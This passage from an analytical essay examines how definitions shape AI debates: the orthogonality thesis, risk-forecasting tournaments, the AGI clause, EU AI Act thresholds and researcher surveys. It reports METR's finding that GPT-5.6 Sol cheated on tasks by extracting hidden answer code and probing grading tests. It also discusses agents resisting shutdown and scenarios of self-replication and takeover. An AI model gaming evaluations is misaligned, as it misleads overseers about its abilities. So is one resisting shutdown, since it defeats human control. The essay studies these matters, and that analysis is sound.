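| The alerts stop working | Does nothing | Finds the fault, if it can check the site in another way |
| Staff decide to switch the agent off during a fault | Carries on as usual | May try to delay them |

Dennett could reply that the pattern includes what the agent would do in these situations, so the agent with habits only ever had the goal of clearing alerts. That seems fair, but the staff have seen only part of the pattern. If they conclude from how it handled ordinary faults that the agent "has the goal" of keeping the site running, and then infer that it will resist being switched off, they are relying on the second sense with evidence only for the first. The choice of sense is therefore not merely verbal when people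 use the word to make predictions.

In hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra almost entirely stopped attacking outside targets once its instructions clearly ruled out internet access. It may have been pursuing the goal of finishing the exercise within the rules it was given, or it may have had habits that a clear prohibition suppresses. Either would explain the change, so the pattern may reveal little about whether Astra had a goal.

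Engineers could look inside a system instead, but they would have to know what its internal states represent. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a low credit score. She asks what the number 13,483 means in one part of the network, and the bank tells her that it means nothing by itself. Cappelen and Dever argue that the meaning of an AI system's states depends partly on things outside the system. So if an engineer finds a state in the website agent that is active whenever the site is running, she can't immediately conclude that it represents the site as running, or that the agent is pursuing that outcome. She would learn more by altering the state and seeing whether the agent's plans change.

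### Is the orthogonality thesis true by definition?

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a step towards something else. The standard example is an extremely intelligent AI system whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

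Müller and Cannon (2021) point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental reasoning, or skill at choosing means to ends. This definition doesn't specify any ends, so "a brilliant agent that cares only about paperclips" is not a contradiction the way "a married bachelor" is. The orthogonality thesis can therefore seem true by definition.

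But the definition shows only that the words don't rule out such an agent. The meanings of "mouse" and "tonne" don't rule out a mouse that weighs a tonne, but its legs would break. Likewise, something about how minds work might prevent a highly skilled agent from having certain goals. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that nothing does, so it is a real proposition.

Simple systems provide some evidence that a system can be equally skilled at pursuing different goals. If programmers reverse the scores that a chess program gives to positions, the same search will make the program as skilled at losing as it was at winning. It is less clear that such a reversal would work for a system that can think about why it is playing.

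The thesis also has exceptions, which Bostrom allowed for by saying that "more or less any" level of intelligence could be combined with "more or less any" final goal. For example, an agent whose final goal was to become as stupid as possible wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Müller and Cannon assume that he had paradoxes like this in mind rather than ethical limits.

Even if the thesis is true, it establishes only what is possible, not what is likely. Showing that advanced AI systems will probably have dangerous goals requires evidence about how engineers train them and what goals that training produces.

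### Müller and Cannon's charge

Müller and Cannon accuse the standard argument for existential risk from AI of using "intelligence" in two senses. With the senses marked, their reconstruction is roughly:

1. AI with **general** superintelligence is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of **instrumental** intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

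General intelligence is the kind people have, and a superintelligent system has far more of it than we do in virtually every area. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true on this reading. But the argument is then invalid, because "intelligence" means something different in each premise.

A defender might say that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon reply that the second premise would then apply only to the instrumental part of a superintelligent system's intelligence, and the rest might affect its goals.

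They also try using one sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If that sense is general intelligence, they find the second premise hard to believe, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that enjoying the game together matters more than winning. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see that this was a bizarre way to live. An AI system that far exceeded people in every area should be able to do the same.

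Müller and Cannon doubt the first premise if both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Programs such as AlphaGo already play the board game Go better than any person, and they threaten nobody, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. A Go program could become dangerous only if it considered the wider world and realised, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. But a program that can realise this should also be able to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon complain that believers in existential risk assume the program can have the first thought but not the second, and that "the line seems to be arbitrary".

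They still think instrumental AI could cause very serious damage if people design or use it badly, though they wouldn't attribute that damage to superintelligence.

### The reply that instrumental skill is enough

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maker could ask itself whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. But it would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. It would nearly always find that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep that goal.

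Häggström describes an exception in which an AI system that makes paperclips is threatened by a more powerful one. The more powerful system will destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker obeys, the other system will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The paperclip maker works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

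He also thinks that Müller and Cannon confuse being able to consider a thought with being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent system could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. Müller and Cannon expect an advanced Go program to think, among other things, that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means "fewer wins at Go", that thought is false, and the program would know it.

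The disputed word is now "better" rather than "intelligent". We can use "Go-better" for whatever leads to more wins at Go and "morally better" for the ordinary moral sense. Both sides can agree that the program would know which actions are Go-better, and perhaps which are morally better too. They disagree about whether knowing that an action is morally better would make the program do it.

Häggström thinks intelligence would lead an agent to adopt better goals only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that discovers them must act on them. He is sceptical of this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but admits that it would defeat most of his reply if it were true. Philosophers disagree about all three parts, and if moral concepts are bedrock, no definition of "intelligence" or "better" will settle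 their disagreement.

Part of Häggström's reply depends on how "final goal" is defined. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maker couldn't recognise that ecosystems matter more and switch goals. Häggström answered that a system that did this never had the goal of maximising paperclips, only the goal of making them until it found something worthier. But if a final goal is by definition one that a system wouldn't abandon for a worthier one, we learn nothing about a machine by saying that it wouldn't abandon its final goal for a worthier one. We would still need to know whether advanced systems will have final goals in this sense. Häggström says it is debatable whether people have final goals at all, and he acknowledges that his answer to Lindenfors is a little circular.

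Häggström's definition of "goal" also rules out a possibility that Müller and Cannon mention, that a system might revise its goals but fail to act on the new ones. He defines an AI system's goal as whatever it acts to achieve, which is close to Dennett's sense. If a goal is instead an internal state, a system could adopt a new one and still act on old habits, like a smoker who has sincerely decided to quit but keeps smoking.

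### Separating breadth from good judgment

Müller and Cannon's general intelligence differs from the skill of a Go program in two ways. It covers far more subjects, and it includes reflecting on which goals are worth having. If we separate these, we get three senses of "intelligence" to try in the argument:

| Sense of "intelligence" | Would people lose control of a superintelligent system? | Could it have any goal? |
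|---|---|---|
| Skill at achieving goals in one area | Not if the area is a board game | Probably |
| Skill at achieving goals in nearly every area | Plausibly | This is what they dispute |
| The same broad skill, plus a disposition to give up goals that aren't worth having | Plausibly | No, by definition |

The argument doesn't equivocate if "intelligence" means broad skill in both premises. Legg and Hutter's definition already requires this breadth. A system with broad skill would understand power supplies, people and off switches, because it would need that knowledge to achieve its goals.

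So Häggström seems to be right that the argument can avoid the charge of equivocation. But Müller and Cannon could drop the charge and keep their main doubt, that a system with such broad understanding might also come to have better goals. This is a claim about how minds develop. People's habit of reflecting on their goals is some evidence for it, although Häggström suggests that people change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want. Researchers could test the claim further by training models of different abilities to pursue a bizarre goal and checking whether the more capable ones abandon it more often. The result might not hold for superintelligent systems, but we would learn more from it than from another definition.

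An intermediate answer is also possible. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, with the idea of picturing a system's goal as something that moves while the system reflects, and asking where it could stop. It could stop almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only at the true morality if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. There might instead be a limited number of stopping points, some good and some terrible, in which case researchers would have to make sure that a system started near a good one.

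### "A truly intelligent machine would not pursue a foolish goal"

People who find the paperclip story silly often make this objection. We can check it in the same way, by asking what "truly intelligent" and "foolish" mean.

If a machine counts as truly intelligent only when it chooses sensible goals, the objection is true by definition, but it gives no reassurance. An engineer might still build a machine that was better than any person at science, business and war, and that used these skills to make paperclips. Refusing to call it truly intelligent would not make it any less dangerous. Stevenson would recognise the word "truly" as a sign of a persuasive definition.

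If "truly intelligent" means only "very skilled at achieving goals in nearly every area", the objection depends on the meaning of "foolish". Sometimes we call a goal foolish because it gets in the way of something else a person wants, as when someone who wants to be rich aims to own the most expensive car in town. A machine with broad skill would tend to avoid goals like that. But a final goal can't be foolish in this way, because it isn't a step towards anything else. Making paperclips is a foolish final goal only in the sense that it isn't worth pursuing for its own sake. The claim that very skilled machines won't have goals that are foolish in this second sense is a real proposition, and Müller and Cannon disagree with Häggström about it.

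The objection is persuasive because people can hear it in all these ways at once, and so they accept the comforting conclusion of the last reading with the certainty of the first.

A supporter of the orthogonality thesis can make the same mistake in reverse. Someone who says "Intelligence is just skill at achieving goals, so a superintelligent system won't question its goals" has shown only that questioning goals isn't part of what they mean by "intelligence". Any actual system will have many properties that this definition doesn't mention. Nguyen (*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) thinks that separate terms for the different aspects of intelligence would make debates more precise, but that conceptual clarity doesn't end disagreements.

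### Forecasters who agreed on the definitions

The conclusion that AI "poses an existential risk" is vague. Häggström takes it to mean only that the probability of catastrophe isn't zero, although his own estimate is around 10% over the next century. People who disagree about whether AI is an existential risk may therefore have different probabilities or different definitions of catastrophe in mind. Researchers have tried to find out how much disagreement remains when everyone estimates the probability of the same outcome.

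The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for two months in 2023 and published the results in 2024. Eleven were sceptics about AI risk: nine "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting events in general, and two experts in a relevant field. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended these eleven.

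In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report asking every participant for the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. They defined this as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted as unrecoverable if it began before 2100 and, for at least a million years, kept either the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars).

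The participants read background material, debated online and had regular video calls with someone from the other side. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. They learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly moved:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
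| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues also varied the outcome, which shows how much a definition can affect the figures. When they asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these forecasts as closer together, which is true of their ratio but not of the gap in percentage points. The concerned estimate was about 170 times the sceptical one for existential catastrophe and 32 times for mass death, but the gap grew from about 20 points to 31. Either way,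 the two groups were not simply disagreeing about whether a catastrophe that left a few survivors in remote places would count as existential.

The sceptics and the concerned came much closer to agreeing when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a halving of the population or a collapse in life satisfaction. The sceptics gave such outcomes a 30% chance and the concerned gave them 40%. So they disagreed more about how soon AI would do terrible harm, and how severe it would be, than about whether it ever would.

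They also disagreed little about whether powerful AI is coming. They used an agreed definition, AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant areas. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that such AI would exist by 2100, and the concerned gave 88%. But the median sceptic didn't expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

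### What the forecasters still disagreed about

The researchers wanted to find cruxes, meaning questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. A good crux had to make a large difference to the estimates and have a reasonable chance of going either way. An alien invasion, for example, would change many estimates but is too unlikely to be a useful crux.

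One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said a real demonstration would worry them more than theoretical arguments had. The concerned said they would be less worried if years of progress passed without one. But learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

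*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about discussions of AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises of such disputes into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The definitions were largely fixed for the forecasters, and most of their remaining disagreements were factual or causal. They disagreed about when AI would far surpass people in every relevant area, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for such a system to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The question about goals is the one the orthogonality thesis leaves open, because it concerns how common dangerous goals will be, not whether they are possible.

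The groups also trusted different kinds of reasoning. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and doubted long theoretical arguments. The concerned thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. They could not settle which comparison to use by defining "catastrophe".

The chosen definition may still have hidden some of the disagreement about AI. An AI system might take control of the world and keep billions of people alive in a growing economy that they no longer run. Many people would call that a catastrophe, but it wouldn't count as one in the main question. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think that such a "takeover" was more likely and an existential catastrophe less likely. The institute asked about takeover separately, but suspects that its definition doesn't match people's intuitions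 about which futures are good or bad.

The project shows that some people disagree enormously about AI risk even when they have agreed on what they are predicting. We can't use it to estimate what share of ordinary arguments about AI risk are verbal, because the researchers chose people they expected to give very different answers to a well-defined question. Anyone whose disagreement was only about words had little chance of being included.

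An earlier and larger tournament had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters debated for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, and neither side changed the other's views much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Most of the later project's questions won't be settled until 2030, and even then it will be hard to know how much to trust the successful forecasters' predictions for 2100.

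Labels such as "sceptic" can also hide agreement. One sceptic told the researchers that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Both might sign a statement that AI is dangerous alongside someone who expects it to kill everyone. They would agree with that person about what governments should do but disagree about almost everything they expect to happen.

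## Definitions fixed by contract, law or survey question

Chalmers uses a Monty Python sketch to show that people can't always set a verbal dispute aside. In the sketch, a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. He and the man he paid may agree about everything each has said, but they have to settle what counts as an argument to know whether anyone has broken the contract. Chalmers thinks the same applies to laws and promises.

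A contract or a law can attach legal consequences to a definition, which Ana's article can't. Suppose a law says that any model that passes test battery B is "aligned", and that anyone may sell an aligned model. Together, these clauses connect passing B with something else, as did the two that got the developer into trouble. But lawmakers can make it legal to sell any model that passes B, while they can't make it true that no such model harms its users.

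Once a rule attaches consequences to a word, people have a reason to dispute what the word means and who decides whether it applies.

### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison remarks that two companies whose agreement depends on when AGI arrives need something more concrete than the phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter.

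Until October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. It could therefore have ended some of Microsoft's rights as its partner by applying a vague word to its own product. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition isn't false just because the people who proposed it profit from a particular verdict, but that their interest makes it less suitable as a public standard. He compares such a definition to a safety standard written by the company it regulates. Microsoft had much the same reason to worry about its private agreement with OpenAI.

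In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that an agreement from the previous year contained a more definite test. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

This definition makes more sense as a term in a contract than as an account of intelligence. A system that only placed advertisements might make $100 billion, while a much more versatile one might face so many competitors that it never made a profit. But the investors wanted to keep their rights until OpenAI could pay them everything it had promised, and the definition served that purpose whether or not it had much to do with what other people called AGI.

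Even the profit test required judgement, because it referred to systems with the *ability* to generate the money. Two accountants could agree about every dollar OpenAI had earned and disagree about how much its latest model would earn over the next ten years, so it still mattered who made the forecast.

In October 2025, the companies changed who decided. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Several things depended on the panel's verdict or on the arrival of AGI:

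- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive right of its Azure cloud service to offer access to OpenAI's models through an API, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft had also secured its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then.

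The announcement didn't say how the contract defined AGI or who would sit on the panel. Appointing a panel doesn't make a definition clearer, but it changes what the parties have to argue about. They can disagree about whether a member is independent, or what evidence OpenAI must hand over. OpenAI could still choose when to declare AGI, but it no longer had the final say because the panel had to verify the declaration.

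In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms without mentioning AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. Willison concluded, and The Decoder reported, that the clause was gone.

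The companies had replaced a disputed word with dates and a sum of money, and their lawyers will probably not dispute whether a date such as 2031 has been reached. But the payments no longer depend on what the technology can do, even though the clause was originally meant to tie them to it. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI in January 2026, the panel would have had to rule on it, and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would have depended on the ruling. When Greg Brockman said in September that he personally thought AGI had arrived, none of the payments in the April announcement depended on whether he was right.

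### A number in the EU's AI Act

A law about AI has to specify which systems it covers. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Such a system may adapt after its release but doesn't have to. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people.

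By this definition, a chess program that learned by playing against itself is an AI system. A program that only carries out its programmers' rules for choosing moves probably isn't, even if it beats every grandmaster. Ana might protest that the second program is just as intelligent, but a company's legal duties depend on what counts as inferring, whether or not she is right. The courts may have to decide what counts in unclear cases.

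The Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

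Engineers often estimate the number of operations as 6 times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of word fragments it was trained on. A model with 100 billion adjustable values and 16 trillion word fragments needs about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. With 17 trillion fragments it needs about 1.02 × 10^25, which is above it. The two models would probably be almost equally capable, but the Act presumes high-impact capabilities only in the second, whose developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks.

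The AI Act shares this defect with other laws that set thresholds. Somebody who turns 18 the day after an election can't vote in it, but is hardly less fit to vote than somebody who turned 18 two days earlier. Lawmakers accept a few odd results near a line so that people can tell which side of it they are on. Before training a model, a developer can estimate how many operations the training will take, but it may not know how capable the model will be until training ends.

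The Act treats the use of more than 10^25 operations as evidence of "systemic risk", not as an operational definition of it. A developer can try to rebut this evidence by arguing that, exceptionally, its model's particular characteristics mean that it poses no systemic risk even though it is above the threshold. For example, a company might use 2 × 10^25 operations on a training run that went badly and produced a model weaker than many trained with fewer operations. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply.

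The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, after considering factors such as its benchmark performance and number of users. So the developer has to show why a model above the threshold should be exempt, and the Commission has to show why a model below it should be covered. Someone who reads that a model is "legally a systemic risk" learns something about how the law treats it, but may learn nothing else about the model except that its training used a lot of computation.

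A proxy like this can become a worse measure of risk over time. Suppose that every year engineers halve the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. A model that would have taken 10^25 operations in 2024 would take 1.25 × 10^24 in 2027. It would pose the same risk, if any, but fall well below the threshold.

The threshold can also cover too many models. High-impact capabilities are those that match the most advanced models, and those models keep improving. A model trained with 10^25 operations could be among the best one year and unremarkable a few years later, but its developer would still have to argue against the Act's presumption that it has high-impact capabilities.

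Engineers can also improve a system without training it further. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on ARC Prize's games with software that preserved its reasoning, which added nothing to the count of its training operations. A company that wants to avoid the extra duties could stop training just before 10^25 operations, or put more effort into methods that don't add to the count.

The Act sensibly allows the Commission to change the threshold as technology develops. But the Commission can only tell that the threshold has become outdated if it has another way to assess the risk. Someone who defined "systemic risk" as 10^25 operations could never discover that the threshold was wrong.

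### All tasks and all occupations

People who write survey questions also stipulate definitions. The answers carry no legal penalties, but journalists and governments quote them, often without the definition.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run a large survey of AI researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Some questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others were about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. In both definitions, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore things for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider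 what would be feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it.

To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The dates in the table are the years in which the averaged forecast reached 50%. Newspapers often call such a date the median prediction, but it isn't the median of each person's single best guess. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business article, gives the figures for the fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

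| Survey taken in | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap is surprising because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could be left. So the second event should come no later than the first, and anyone who gives the first a 50% chance by 2047 should give the second at least the same chance.

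This doesn't prove that any individual researcher was inconsistent, because the survey often put different versions of a question to different people. The question about tasks had 1,714 respondents, and the one about occupations had 774. But if the two groups were chosen at random, they should have had similar opinions, yet their answers were 69 years apart.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. If both definitions describe the same event, they think the difference must come from how the questions were framed. They also consider differences between the questions unrelated to tasks or occupations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to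 name an occupation that would be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon at work may have made full automation seem further away.

In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two more explanations. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Or they may have answered as if asked when employers would adopt the machines, even though the researchers had told them not to. If so, the researchers had stipulated one sense and some respondents had slipped back into another, as the writers Swartz discusses do within a few pages.

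Grace and colleagues got a third estimate by asking people how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had happened while they had worked there, then extending that rate of progress. The typical figure was 19 years, much closer to the 24 for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations. This is some reason to take the date for tasks more seriously, though progress may not continue at the same rate and the figure was for one area at a time.

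Answers also varied with how the question was asked, even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the participants named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. For all tasks, the first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. A precise definition of the event can't settle which forecast is more accurate. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is better, so they gave the two equal weight.

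The same survey includes estimates of how likely AI is to end in disaster, and Portfolio reports that the median was 10% in the 2024 round, up from 5% in 2023. The question covered human extinction and any similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A headline that says researchers see a 10% chance of extinction therefore omits half of the definition. A researcher who thinks machines will take control but keep people alive could have given a high figure.

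The forecasts of 2042 and 2098 were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. About 10% of the 19,874 researchers invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because the survey drew its names from conferences where those companies now publish less. The dates are therefore a weak guide to what will happen, but the gap between them is good evidence that people's answers depend on more than the definition they are given.

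Comparing surveys by their labels is also risky. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that used the same initials, HLMI, for "human-level machine intelligence". Machines would reach this when they could together perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Suppose machines could do 95% of those tasks better than the median worker, but at twice the cost. HLMI would have arrived by the 2019 survey's definition, but not by AI Impacts's.

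### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has two questions about general AI. In July 2026, the median forecast was 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 2032 for the first "general" one. Each question lists what a single system has to do:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound |
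| Knowledge and reasoning | Solve puzzles about what pronouns refer to, and do well in a school mathematics exam | Average at least 90% on exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Other skills | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and solve difficult programming problems |

One person could give both median dates, because the second list is harder, so the four-year difference between them doesn't show that the forecasters disagree. The model car may account for much of the difference, since a system could be excellent at mathematics and programming years before it has hands that can fit small parts together. Unlike the gap between tasks and occupations, this one has an obvious explanation in the questions' wording.

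Forecasters also have to predict when someone will show that a system has met the conditions. The Turing test in the easier question comes from a prize competition that no longer runs. A forecaster might believe a system could already do everything on the list, but still name a later year because no laboratory has tested one system on all of it. In that case, the 2028 forecast is partly about what people will choose to test.

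There are real forecasts that AGI will arrive in 2028, 2032, 2042 and 2098, but each is for a different question. Someone who thinks that AGI has already arrived in a weaker sense could accept all four.

### When cheating counts as success

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR first estimates how long each task in a collection takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts how likely a system is to succeed at tasks of each length. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this probability falls to 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the system would complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, not that it works for two hours.

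This sounds like a definition that leaves little to argue about. But in June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same set of tests:

| How METR treats attempts that involve cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, which is its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
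| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code in its early submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used for grading. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

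To see how the rule can matter so much, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if we discard those attempts. The same behaviour therefore makes tasks of this length longer than the model's 50% horizon under the first rule, shorter than it under the second, and equal to it under the third.

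A dispute between someone who defends 11.3 hours and someone who defends 270 may therefore be largely verbal. They can agree about what Sol did in every attempt but disagree about whether to call some attempts successes. Without the word "success", we can say that one estimate concerns how often Sol completes tasks within the rules and the other how often it gets a passing score by any means. An employer who wants working software will care about the first. A company worried about a model that breaks into protected files may learn something from the second, although a model could be good at cheating on tests and little else.

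None of the three rules shows how many of these tasks Sol could have solved if it had been unable to cheat. If METR counts the attempts as failures, it assumes Sol would have solved none of the tasks, and if it counts them as successes, it assumes Sol would have solved them all. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR could learn more by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again.

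METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Even its standard rule depends on catching the cheating, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats. It also says 270 hours is far outside the range in which its tasks give reliable results. When it judged that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, it relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

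If a law required a licence for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, Sol would need one under two of these rules but not under METR's standard one. Lawmakers would have to write the scoring rule into the law and decide who applies it. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says this didn't change its conclusions but warns the public not to rely on the arrangement as robust formal oversight.
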